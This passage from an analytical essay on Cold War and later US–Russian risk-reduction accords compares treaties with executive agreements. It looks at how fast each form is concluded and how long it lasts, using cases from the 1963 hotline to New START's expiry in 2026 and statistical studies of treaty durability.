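The hotline memorandum took 190 days from the American proposal to signature, and the Soviet Union took 114 of those days to accept the idea. If the memorandum had then needed another 66 days to enter into force, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty signed the same summer did, the whole process would have taken 256 days, about a third longer.

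This probably overstates the practical loss, because officials can order equipment and plan circuits while senators deliberate. The satellite circuits in the 1971 upgrade took more than six years to start working, so a two-month wait for the Senate would have made little difference.

The executive form saved proportionally even less time for the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The State Department proposed talks more than 1,500 days before the agreement was signed, and the Soviet Union took about 32 months of that time to agree to them. A wait as long as the ABM Treaty's 69 days would have added less than 5 percent to the total.

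In both cases, getting the adversary to agree was the bigger obstacle, as it was with the Limited Test Ban Treaty. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, dates the first proposal to stop nuclear tests to 1955 and the start of serious negotiations with the Soviet Union to 1958. The two sides disagreed for years about how to verify a complete ban before they settled for a partial one. The 66 days after signature were a small part of the time the treaty took.

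### Sixteen years for the test treaties

In these comparisons the treaty route adds little time, but the treaties used are ones that moved quickly. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took much longer.

In March 1974 Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed in principle to ban nuclear tests above a certain size. An American delegation flew to Moscow in May for what Washington called "technical discussions". The delegation had a complete treaty after five weeks, its deputy leader recalls (Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*). At the summit, the two sides set the limit at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the treaty on 3 July.

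The negotiators met that deadline partly by postponing the hardest problem, which was how to treat peaceful nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosives for civil engineering, including excavation and putting out oil-well fires. A government could learn something about weapons from any such explosion, so exempting them would have undermined the limit. The two sides left them to a separate agreement, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty. Negotiations on it began in October 1974 and lasted 18 months, according to FAS.

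The solution was to classify explosions by place. Any nuclear explosion at a declared weapons site would count as a weapons test, and any elsewhere as peaceful. No single peaceful explosion could exceed 150 kilotons, and inspectors could check the larger groups of explosions. By the time the treaty was ready, both governments had mostly lost interest in large peaceful explosions, and they never really used the treaty.

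President Gerald Ford waited for this second treaty before sending either to the Senate. He submitted both on 29 July 1976, so the Senate could not act on the first until 757 days after Nixon had signed it.

The Congressional Research Service describes several setbacks that followed. In 1977 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted to send the treaties to the floor, but held them back so that the Senate could deal with the Panama Canal treaties. President Carter did not push for them because he wanted to ban all nuclear tests. In 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to endorse them without stronger verification, but the Soviet Union wanted them ratified before any new talks on verification.

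The delay in ratification helped to sustain the doubts that were causing it. The 1974 text required each side to give the other data on the geology of its test sites and the yields of some past tests, but only after ratification. Seismologists needed these data to estimate the size of an explosion from its tremors. Without them, US government scientists could not refute American critics who accused the Soviet Union of cheating, because the same tremors were consistent with yields above or below the limit. Ifft reports that experts eventually accepted British estimates of the Soviet tests, which were lower than the American ones, though he still does not know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

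In 1987 Reagan asked the Senate to consent to both treaties on the condition that he would not ratify them until it had also approved new verification protocols. Some senators objected to this two-stage process, and the Senate did not vote. New talks with the Soviet Union began that November. In August and September 1988 each side measured a nuclear test at the other's site, using a cable in a hole near the explosive. The governments signed the new protocols on 1 June 1990, the Senate consented on 25 September, and the treaties entered into force on 11 December.

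Once the new protocols were ready, the treaties needed only 193 more days. The Senate never voted the treaties down, and for much of the time the president did not want a vote, so the two-thirds rule can't explain the whole delay. But the treaty form still mattered, because the need for ratification gave each new administration a chance to reconsider what an earlier one had signed. An accord that took effect on signature would have started the data exchange in 1974, before Carter or Reagan took office.

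### Keeping a promise before it is binding

In 1976 the two governments separately announced that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit while they waited for ratification. This was a real restriction, since Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above that level between 1972 and 1976, some of them many times larger. The limit therefore took effect in practice about 14 years before the treaty entered into force, although without the verification that both sides had thought essential.

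Governments treated SALT II, a 1979 treaty on strategic arms, in much the same way. It never entered into force, but both sides complied with it until 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The date on which limits of this kind enter into force can be a poor guide to when governments change their behaviour.

But Congress can block this option. The United States and Russia signed START II, another treaty on strategic arms, in January 1993. The Senate consented three years later, but the Russian parliament did not approve it until April 2000. Starting in fiscal year 1998, Congress barred spending on retiring the weapons START II would eliminate unless the treaty entered into force. Many members thought this would encourage Russia to approve it. The other government's legislature can also delay a treaty, as Russia's did here.

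An accord like the hotline is harder to observe before it enters into force. A government can decide on its own not to conduct a large nuclear test, but it needs the other government to operate a communications link. Before the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force, both sides went without the parts that needed cooperation, such as the data exchange. Two governments could agree to start a link provisionally while a treaty was pending, but that would be another agreement that the executive made without the Senate. Immediate entry into force is therefore probably worth more to a communications accord than to a limit on weapons.

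### What larger samples show

*An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) provides the best systematic data. It covers 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed, using records of the treaty process from 1967 to 2011. Presidents took an average of 1.8 years to send a treaty to the Senate, which then took an average of two years to consent. The United States eventually ratified about three-quarters of the treaties.

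The typical treaty probably moved faster than these averages suggest, because a few very long waits can raise an average considerably. The longest wait was 43 years for submission and 41 years for consent. In 2003, by contrast, protocols to admit new members to NATO went from signature to Senate consent in about two months.

The sample is also a poor match for Cold War accords with the Soviet Union. Kelley and Pevehouse left out bilateral treaties because most cover routine subjects, such as tax and extradition, and the Senate often approves them in batches. They left out executive agreements too, so their figures measure how long the treaty route takes, not how much time a president saves by avoiding it.

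Their explanation for the delays fits the test treaties well. Senate floor time and a president's political capital are limited, so even a treaty with enough votes can be put off for something its supporters value more. They found that presidents with more allies in Congress took longer to submit treaties, apparently because those presidents preferred to use a friendly Congress for other priorities. When the share of seats held by the president's party was one standard deviation higher, the predicted delay was about a year longer. The committee made the same kind of trade-off in 1977 when it put the Panama Canal treaties first, although in that case one treaty displaced another.

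Two treaties from 1990 also show how much the Senate's speed depends on priority. President George H. W. Bush submitted both on 26 September, and according to the Congressional Research Service, both would probably have been executive agreements if senators had not pressed for treaties. The Senate took 13 days to consent to the settlement that ended the wartime Allies' rights in Germany, and 355 days to consent to a maritime boundary with the Soviet Union.

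*Delayed Ratification* (2011), a study of many bilateral investment treaties, also found that greater legal hurdles delayed ratification. It found that political constraints did so only under some conditions, and that governments ratified faster when they were better able to foresee the obstacles.

The older American averages may understate how long a treaty signed now would take. The Senate approved just over 15 treaties a year between 1930 and 1999, according to Just Security, an online forum on national security law, but Trump submitted only one in the first two years of his first term. This is evidence that treaties became less common. It only indirectly suggests that they became slower, because a president who expected quick consent would have had less reason to avoid the Senate.

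### Does the prospect of a Senate vote slow the talks?

The executive form may also save time before signature. Negotiators who expect hostile questions from the Senate may insist on more detailed terms, and the Congressional Research Service attributes the growing complexity of arms control treaties to Congress and the executive both wanting adequate verification. Foreign governments may also hold back if they doubt that the Senate will consent. Kelley and Pevehouse quote a former State Department Legal Adviser who called this lack of confidence a serious problem for American negotiators.

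Senators themselves have worried that the conditions they attach to treaties could slow later negotiations. In 1992 the Senate made its consent to START I, the first strategic arms reduction treaty, conditional on the president seeking arrangements to monitor nuclear stockpiles. The Armed Services Committee objected partly because it feared the condition would slow the START II negotiations. The Foreign Relations Committee kept the condition but said it would not apply to START II, because it would probably delay that treaty.

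The speed of individual negotiations does not fit the claim well. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty went from agreement in principle to signature in about four months at most, even though it was a treaty with a detailed verification protocol. The much simpler hotline took 190 days from its proposal, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement took more than four years, although neither faced a Senate vote. Ifft credits the speed of the 1974 test ban talks to clear goals from political leaders, negotiators with authority to make hard decisions, and the approaching summit.

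That example is weaker than it looks, because the two sides had postponed some of the work. They still had to negotiate a separate treaty on peaceful explosions and discuss what would happen if a test slightly exceeded the limit by mistake. They discussed such mistakes in late 1974 and again in 1976, and the United States told the Soviet Union that their understanding would become part of the public record when the treaty went to the Senate. The negotiators had settled the verification terms in five weeks, but replacing them took from November 1987 to June 1990. The speed of the negotiation may therefore have contributed to the delay in ratification.

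The evidence is too thin to rule out that the executive form saved time. In these cases, any effect was smaller than that of a summit deadline or Soviet reluctance. But governments signed all of these accords, so comparing signature dates will miss any negotiations that never started because of the prospect of a Senate vote.

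## Do treaties last longer than executive agreements?

An accord that takes effect on signature spares the president a wait, but a later government may find it easier to abandon. The main statistical test of this is Nyarko (2019). *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* tracks 7,966 agreements, on every subject, that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, and finds that treaties stayed in force much longer than executive agreements. In its headline estimate, a treaty made in 1982 had a 15 percent chance of ending by 2012, while a comparable executive agreement had a 50 percent chance.

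The difference is large, but hardly any of the agreements it is based on resemble the hotline memorandum, and two critics doubt that the study measures reliability.

### How the study measured survival

The data come from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of the treaties and executive agreements that bind the United States. Nyarko treated an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. He started in 1982 because an index he needed first appeared that year, and stopped in 2012 because the department published no separate edition for the next two years. The dates are slightly imprecise. For example, START I expired on 5 December 2009 but was still in the 2010 list.

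Nyarko used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Many of the agreements were still in force in 2012, so their full lifespans were unknown and could not simply be averaged. Survival analysis estimates the risk that an agreement will end at each age. An agreement signed in 2005 and still in force in 2012 counts as having survived seven years, with no guess about how much longer it would last.

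He used a common form of survival analysis called the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the risk that an agreement of age t ends then, given that it has lasted that long. The baseline risk, h₀(t), can change with age in any way. Each x is a feature of the agreement, such as its legal form or its subject, and each b measures how much that feature raises or lowers the risk. If x₁ is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, e^b₁ is the treaty's risk divided by the executive agreement's.

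The two headline percentages imply that, at any given age, the treaty was roughly a quarter as likely to end as the executive agreement (a ratio of about 0.23). If the risk stayed constant over the 30 years, it would be about 0.5 percent a year for the treaty and 2.3 percent for the executive agreement.

The model assumes that this ratio is the same for young and old agreements. Nyarko argues in the notes that the estimate is a useful average even if the ratio varies with age. The percentages are for one hypothetical defence agreement with Mexico, made under Reagan. Both could be higher or lower for another partner or subject, but the ratio between the risks would stay the same in the model.

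Nyarko controlled for the subject of the agreement, the partner country, the president who signed it, and how much support that president had in Congress. These controls matter because treaties and executive agreements tend to cover different subjects. If the United States made most of its tax agreements as treaties, and tax agreements lasted a long time whatever their form, someone comparing the two forms without controls would wrongly attribute that durability to the treaty form. Controlling for subject did not change the estimate much.

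### How much of this applies to the hotline?

The hotline memorandum, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the ABM Treaty are too old to be in the sample. The second hotline upgrade, signed in 1984, is recent enough, but a few such accords could not noticeably affect an estimate based on thousands of agreements.

The study also does not separate out sole executive agreements, which the two risk-reduction accords most likely were. Nyarko cites two estimates, one covering 1883 to 1957 and the other 1946 to 1972, that they make up between 5 and 6 percent of American agreements. If that share has held, the sample contains about 450 of them, among thousands of agreements that Congress authorised by statute. They could be much less or much more durable than the rest, and the overall result would look about the same. Separating them would require searching the statutes for each agreement to see whether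 Congress had authorised it.

Nyarko also separated out the agreements that Congress approved after the president had negotiated them. To find them, he took an existing list of statutes and looked for agreements with the country concerned in the two years before each act. For these agreements, the gap with treaties nearly disappeared.

This counts against the idea that the two-thirds vote makes treaties last, because these agreements needed only simple majorities. They may last because legislators voted on a particular text, or because presidents and Congress seek such votes only for agreements they already expect to keep. However, there are few such agreements, and most of the statutes concern trade. Of five that do not, only one put a specific agreement into effect, a 1985 act on nuclear cooperation with China. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a security accord would fare,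 and it is no direct evidence about accords on which Congress never voted.

The sample also does not count treaties that the Senate never approved as failures, because it includes agreements only once they are in force. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, mentions two recent examples, the conventions on disability rights and the law of the sea. A president choosing a form before signature has to consider the risk of failure in the Senate as well as the risk that the agreement later collapses.

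Kelley and Pevehouse found that the United States eventually ratified about three-quarters of the multilateral treaties it signed. If the same share applied here, a newly signed treaty would have about a 64 percent chance of being in force 30 years later, compared with 50 percent for an executive agreement that took effect at once. The treaty's advantage would shrink from 35 points to 14. This calculation is only illustrative, because it mixes two different samples and ignores the time spent waiting for ratification.

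### Agreements meant to be short

The most damaging criticism of Nyarko's study is that many executive agreements end because their negotiators meant them to. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, points out that Nyarko controlled for many factors but not for how long the parties intended an agreement to last.

Food aid is her clearest example. Under a 1954 act, the United States made many agreements to sell surplus crops to poorer countries, including four with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967. The quantities changed each time, and some of the later agreements dropped tobacco and tallow, but all four included cotton. An analysis that follows individual agreements would count this as a series of endings, even though the cooperation continued and both governments benefited from being able to adjust the terms to supply and demand.

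A short term can even make cooperation possible. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers wanted room for the growth they expected. They could all accept a temporary division because they knew they would renegotiate it. Later agreements changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent in 1983.

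Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, 76 of which included the United States. Her coders judged whether each agreement faced a high risk of unforeseen changes that would alter its benefits and burdens. A separate group recorded each agreement's terms, so that neither set of answers would influence the other. Among the 76 American agreements, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to face such uncertainty and to have a fixed term. Both differences were statistically significant despite the small sample.

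Koremenos shows that Nyarko left out an important factor, intended duration. But Koremenos did not rerun Nyarko's analysis with that factor included, so it is unclear how much of the gap he found would remain. Swaine reports Nyarko's partial answer, which is that governments may choose an early expiry date because they doubt that the promise will hold. If so, controlling for intended duration would remove some of the unreliability Nyarko was trying to measure. This reply seems reasonable for a military agreement with an unsteady partner, but poor for an agreement to ship cotton.

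The objection also applies differently to the two Cold War accords. The hotline memorandum has no fixed term. The Incidents at Sea Agreement has terms as short as those of a food aid agreement, but because they renew automatically, it would appear in *Treaties in Force* as one long-lived agreement. If the two navies had signed a new text every three years, the same cooperation would have appeared as a series of short-lived agreements. How long an agreement appears to last therefore depends largely on its renewal clause, which drafters can write into either a treaty or an executive agreement.

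Swaine objects that the list does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the other country may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the text with a better one. Only an American withdrawal reflects directly on American reliability. The list also keeps agreements that governments violate or have forgotten, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts". Nyarko accepts that he cannot observe disuse, but sees no clear reason why it should be more common with one legal form than the other.

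Neither critic disputes that treaties stay on the list longer than executive agreements on similar subjects. Their objections undermine the inference that the same promise would last longer if the president made it as a treaty. Nyarko himself notes that a causal reading would require the choice of form, after controls, to be unrelated to anything else that affects how long an agreement lasts, and that nobody can verify this. The abstract of an earlier draft by Nyarko attributed the gap to the political effort needed to win Senate consent, but the published abstract does not.

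He does argue that hidden differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Controlling for subject made little difference, so to explain the whole gap, agreements on the same subject would have to differ more, in ways that affect how long they last, than agreements on different subjects do. That may be more plausible than it sounds, because "defence" can include both a promise to protect an ally and an arrangement to lend it equipment for a year, and a president is much more likely to take the promise to the Senate.

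### Why Senate consent might help

Scholars have suggested several ways the treaty process could make an accord last. One, developed by John Setear and Lisa Martin, is signalling. A foreign government cannot directly see whether an American president intends to keep a promise, but it can see the effort he puts into winning two-thirds of the Senate, which takes time, favours and political capital. A president who expects the accord to matter for decades may think this effort worthwhile, whereas one who expects to drop it soon probably will not. On this theory, the effort makes the treaty credible, and abolishing the treaty route would deprive sincere presidents of a way to show their commitment.

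Martin thought the difference in political effort was greatest between treaties and sole executive agreements. Signalling theory therefore predicts the largest difference in durability between these two types, but Nyarko could not identify which agreements were sole executive agreements.

The theory also requires that the president choose the form and that the other government know the choice before it commits itself. Swaine doubts both conditions. Senators sometimes force a president to use a treaty, in which case the form is better evidence about the Senate than about the president. Swaine also thinks it unlikely that other governments usually learn the choice that early, especially in negotiations among many countries.

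Treaties may also last longer because they need broad support in the Senate. To get 67 votes, a president normally needs senators from both parties, and their joint support is more likely to survive a change of government. Hearings may help too, because they bring objections into the open. If the president's opponents examine an accord and still vote for it, a foreign government learns that the commitment does not depend on the president alone. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway has argued instead that treaties can be less reliable than congressional-executive agreements, partly because a treaty often needs a separate law to take effect at home and Congress may not pass one. She also argued that presidents can leave treaties more easily, which other scholars dispute.

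These mechanisms probably matter less for a communications link than for a cut in weapons. A government that has destroyed its missiles is exposed if the other side later changes its mind, so it has good reason to want proof of long-term intentions first. Installing a teleprinter is much less risky, and a government can check whether the other side is still keeping the promise by sending a message.

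Treaties may also last longer without being more credible. Swaine suggests that presidents and senators may reserve the treaty process for agreements with large benefits or drawbacks, and that treaties last longer as a by-product. About 20 percent of multilateral agreements in Nyarko's data are treaties, a much higher share than among American agreements with any single country, and Koremenos notes that agreements with many parties are harder to replace. An outdated treaty might also stay in force because nobody wants to seek the Senate's consent to a replacement.

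More recent research gives some reason to doubt that presidents will undo what their predecessors did alone. In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) studied executive orders, which are presidential instructions to the government, issued between 1937 and 2021. About 75 percent had never been revoked. Their explanation is that some orders have consequences that a successor cannot easily reverse, so political conditions at the time have less influence on whether a later president revokes them.

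An executive agreement might benefit from the same effect once officials have bought equipment and trained people to use it. But the comparison with executive orders is loose, because an order has no foreign partner who might withdraw, or who might complain if the president did. Officials may also ignore an order that nobody has revoked, which is Swaine's zombie problem again.

### Did Moscow insist on treaties?

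If treaties send a valuable signal, foreign governments should sometimes demand them. Nyarko's examples include SALT II and the 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), in which George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to reduce their countries' deployed strategic warheads. On this reading, Moscow wanted a treaty because it would bind the United States more firmly than an executive agreement.

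Swaine disputes both cases. He writes that the Senate, not the Soviet Union, compelled the use of a treaty for SALT II. Soviet officials did object to one American plan to put some of the commitments in a separate short-term protocol, and they demanded that these go in the treaty. But their complaint was about the commitments' duration and status, not about which American legislators would vote on them.

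According to Swaine, the United States first proposed that each side make its own non-binding pledge for SORT. Russia demanded binding commitments, and the Bush administration conceded. American senators then demanded specifically a treaty. Nyarko's source is a May 2002 newspaper report whose headline said Putin had won a formal treaty. That is compatible with Swaine's account if the reporters used "treaty" to mean any binding agreement.

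Nyarko's remaining example, American bases in the Philippines, comes closer to what signalling theory predicts, because the Philippine government wanted both countries' senates to consider a new agreement. But Swaine attributes this to the government's view of Philippine law. The United States resisted sending the agreement to its own Senate, and the Philippine Senate ended the matter by rejecting it.

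Even if Swaine is right about SORT, the Russian demand probably made congressional approval more likely to be needed. Once the Bush administration had agreed to be legally bound to reduce its warheads, section 33 made it hard to use a sole executive agreement, so the demand could lead to a treaty even if Russia did not care about the Senate's role.

The Soviet Union's other accords also suggest that it cared more about binding commitments than about Senate consent. It accepted the SALT I Interim Agreement with approval by an act of Congress, and the hotline memorandum, the accidents accord and the Incidents at Sea Agreement without a congressional vote.

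## Which risk-reduction accords survived, and did their legal form matter?

The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired on 5 February 2026. The hotline memorandum and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the Senate never voted on, are still in force. So are two executive agreements from the late 1980s that help the two governments warn each other of missile launches. The accords made without the Senate have therefore survived better than the treaties.

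The treaties that ended mostly limited weapons and the surviving executive agreements did not, so the difference in the count may come from what the governments promised rather than from legal form. An accord can also remain in force while nobody carries it out, so the table separates legal survival from practice. "In force" means that neither government is known to have ended the accord.

| Accord | Form | Legal position, November 2026 | Practice |
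|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum, 1963 | Executive agreement | In force | Link worked continuously until at least 2020 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Executive agreement | In force | Last known annual review in May 2021 |
| Risk reduction centers, 1987 | Executive agreement | In force | Carried a Russian launch warning in November 2024 |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Executive agreement | In force | Russia promised in 2023 to keep giving notice |
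| US–China maritime consultation agreement, 1998 | Executive agreement | In force | China cancelled meetings in 2022; latest meeting November 2026 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Treaty | Ended June 2002 | None |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Treaty | Ended August 2019 | None |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Treaty | United States left November 2020 | Other members still fly |
| New START, 2010 | Treaty | Expired February 2026 | Inspections stopped in 2020, data exchange in 2023 |

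### What the executive agreements still do

The hotline has operated continuously since 1963, according to Miller, but leaders have used it rarely and not always to calm things down. In the weeks before the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, neither government sent anything over it. During the war they exchanged twenty messages, and in one of the last the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". President Johnson responded by moving a fleet towards the Syrian coast. President Carter later claimed that, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he used the link to send the toughest message of his presidency.

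None of this violated the memorandum, and neither does leaving the line unused. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that a secure line between the two presidents existed but was not in use. Because leaders can ignore the memorandum without violating it, its compliance record is bound to be good.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is harder to keep because it requires an annual meeting and careful behaviour from every captain and pilot. Its latest three-year term would have begun automatically in May 2026. The meetings lapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* (2015) reported the June 2015 meeting as the first since the crisis began. A caption in All Hands (2015), the US Navy's magazine, places that meeting in Naples.

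Reviews followed every summer for the next four years. Admiral John Richardson, then the Navy's top officer, told Stars and Stripes (2016) that the Americans had used the 2016 meeting to complain about Russian flying. He also said it was in Naples, but U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* puts it in Moscow on 8 June, so he was probably thinking of the year before. The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020. The delegations met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Neither navy seems to have announced a review since.

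The break may have begun before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Washington and Moscow suspended high-level military contact in the autumn of 2021, according to CBS News' *U.S. and Russia agree to resume high-level military-to-military communication*. They agreed to restore it on 5 February 2026, the day New START expired. Some lower-level contact continued because the two militaries kept an emergency line open throughout the war, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*. That line helps prevent clashes, but it does not replace the review that the 1972 agreement requires.

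The reviews did not ensure that pilots followed the rules. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made several low passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In November 2017, four months after that year's review, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea, according to Moss's article for the U.S. Naval Institute. *Countering Russia at Sea*, an undated post on the institute's blog, describes the two sides reaffirming the agreement each year "in theory" while Russia strayed from it in practice. After the reviews stopped, there was at least one collision. In March 2023, according to the United States, a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea and brought it down.

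The agreement had worked better in its early years. Incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years after it took effect, according to Pedrozo (2012) in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab–Israeli war without a serious incident. Better relations, which also made the agreement possible, may explain some of that improvement. But the agreement had the same legal form in 1973 as in 2023, so its form cannot explain why the two sides followed it so much better in the earlier period.

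In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital to exchange notifications around the clock. At the Moscow summit the following May, they agreed to use the centers to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. That agreement, as quoted by the German foundation KAS, aimed to prevent war caused by "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". Both accords took effect on signature.

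The centers also carried notifications for the arms treaties, including about 25,000 under New START by early 2023. Most of those notifications have stopped, but the channel was still working in November 2024. A Pentagon spokeswoman said Russia used nuclear risk reduction channels to warn the United States shortly before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement covers only strategic missiles, so Russia may not have been obliged to give a warning.

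At least one executive agreement of this kind was never carried out. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin signed a memorandum to create a joint center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would share early-warning data on missile launches. The center never opened, partly because the two governments could not settle questions of tax and liability. Unlike the existing centers, it required them to house foreign officers in a shared building and agree on their legal status. The executive form allowed the presidents to sign the memorandum quickly but did not solve those problems.

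### How the treaties ended

The ABM Treaty and the Incidents at Sea Agreement are useful to compare because the United States and the Soviet Union signed them a day apart in Moscow, and each side could leave either with six months' notice. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice under the ABM Treaty because it prohibited the nationwide missile defence he wanted, and the treaty ended the following June. The naval agreement did not prevent anything he wanted to do, and he kept it in force.

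The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, could build these missiles without limit. Whichever motive mattered more, the treaty stopped the United States from building a weapon that some of its officials wanted.

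Open Skies is the most useful of these cases because it was a confidence-building measure in treaty form. It limited no weapons, but the United States still withdrew, which suggests that accords of this sort are not naturally durable. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020, complaining that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and the United States left in November. Russia left a year later, and the remaining members kept the treaty in force.

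Open Skies required far more than a hotline, though. Each member had to let foreign military aircraft photograph its territory, on routes the visitors largely chose. Full participation also required maintaining special aircraft and cameras, and the American planes were old and due for expensive replacement. In return, the United States got pictures its satellites could often have taken, although its allies valued them more. The burden of compliance could therefore explain the treaty's failure about as well as its legal form could.

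New START ended in stages. According to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026), the treaty's main limits were 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers on each side, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia formally closed its sites to inspectors, arguing that sanctions, flight bans and visa problems kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The pandemic also interrupted the Incidents at Sea reviews, but those resumed in 2021. A government at odds with another can receive a naval delegation much more easily than it can admit inspectors to its missile bases.

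In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He objected to American inspections of Russian nuclear sites while, he said, the United States and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and the treaty remained formally in force. Mallory Stewart, a State Department official quoted in NTI's *Risky Business*, expected Russia to keep to the central limits but to end inspections, data exchanges and most notifications. The United States and the Soviet Union had likewise observed only part of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty before ratifying it.

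New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two presidents had used in 2021, so it could not be extended again in 2026. Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, and Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If it expires, it expires." The two sides reportedly reached a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Nearly eight months later, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

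Under section 33, a new binding promise to keep the old ceilings would normally have needed a treaty or an act of Congress. An informal understanding could avoid that requirement but would not be binding. Section 33 did not cause the expiry, however. Trump's stated objection was that the limits left out China, and he would presumably have had the same objection even if he could have renewed them by signature alone.

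In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and accepted no limits, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Can a president leave a treaty alone?

The Constitution has a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them. Many treaties, including the ABM Treaty, have a clause that lets a government withdraw after giving notice. These clauses make withdrawal lawful under international law, but they do not determine who may give notice on behalf of the United States.

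The leading case on whether a president can end a treaty alone is *Goldwater v. Carter*. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, giving the one year's notice it required. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that the president needed the approval of the Senate or of Congress. A year later the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought it was a political question that courts should not decide. Lewis Powell thought the case was premature, because Congress as a body had not yet confronted the president. William Brennan would have upheld Carter's decision, but only because ending the treaty followed from recognising the government in Beijing.

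The Court therefore did not hold that presidents may withdraw from treaties on their own, but presidents have kept doing so and judges have not stopped them. When 32 members of the House challenged Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, a federal district court also dismissed their suit.

Powell's reasoning left open the possibility that judges would step in if Congress itself objected. Congress moved slightly toward an objection in December 2019, when it required the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from Open Skies. The administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting. That September, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in an opinion that the requirement was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's exclusive authority to execute treaties and conduct diplomacy. The opinion binds the executive branch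 in practice, but no court has resolved the dispute.

Congress went much further for NATO. A December 2023 statute forbids the president to suspend or end American membership without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, and bars spending on an unauthorised withdrawal. This would be a real obstacle if it is constitutional. But the argument that a president may ignore a 120-day waiting period applies with more force to a requirement for congressional consent. Other NATO members might also accept a president's notice of withdrawal as valid under the treaty, whatever Congress had required.

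The 2023 statute does not protect arms control or risk-reduction accords. Hardly anyone disputes that a president may end a sole executive agreement on his own authority, and presidents have in practice claimed the same power over treaties. Statistics suggest that treaties last longer on average, but if so, this is probably not because the law makes them harder to leave.

Legal form may matter more when a later president wants to rejoin an accord. A president could restore a hotline by signing a new memorandum, but returning to a treaty may require another two-thirds Senate vote. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith has argued that the Senate's original consent can be enough, but that argument remains largely untested, and Biden chose not to rejoin the Open Skies Treaty. An executive agreement may therefore be easier to restore after a president withdraws from it, even if it is no harder to leave.

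### One warning, two agreements

New START and the 1988 executive agreement both required advance notice of missile tests. When Russia suspended the treaty, it also had to decide what to do about the similar promise in the executive agreement. This comparison comes closer than any other in the record to holding the content of the promises constant while the legal form varies.

Russia stopped giving notifications under New START but said it would keep giving launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, repeated this after Washington announced that it would stop supplying data on the status and location of its missiles and launchers from 1 June 2023. He said, in remarks carried by China Daily, that keeping the older procedures would preserve some transparency and help avoid "further dangerous escalations". The United States said it would also keep giving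 launch notices.

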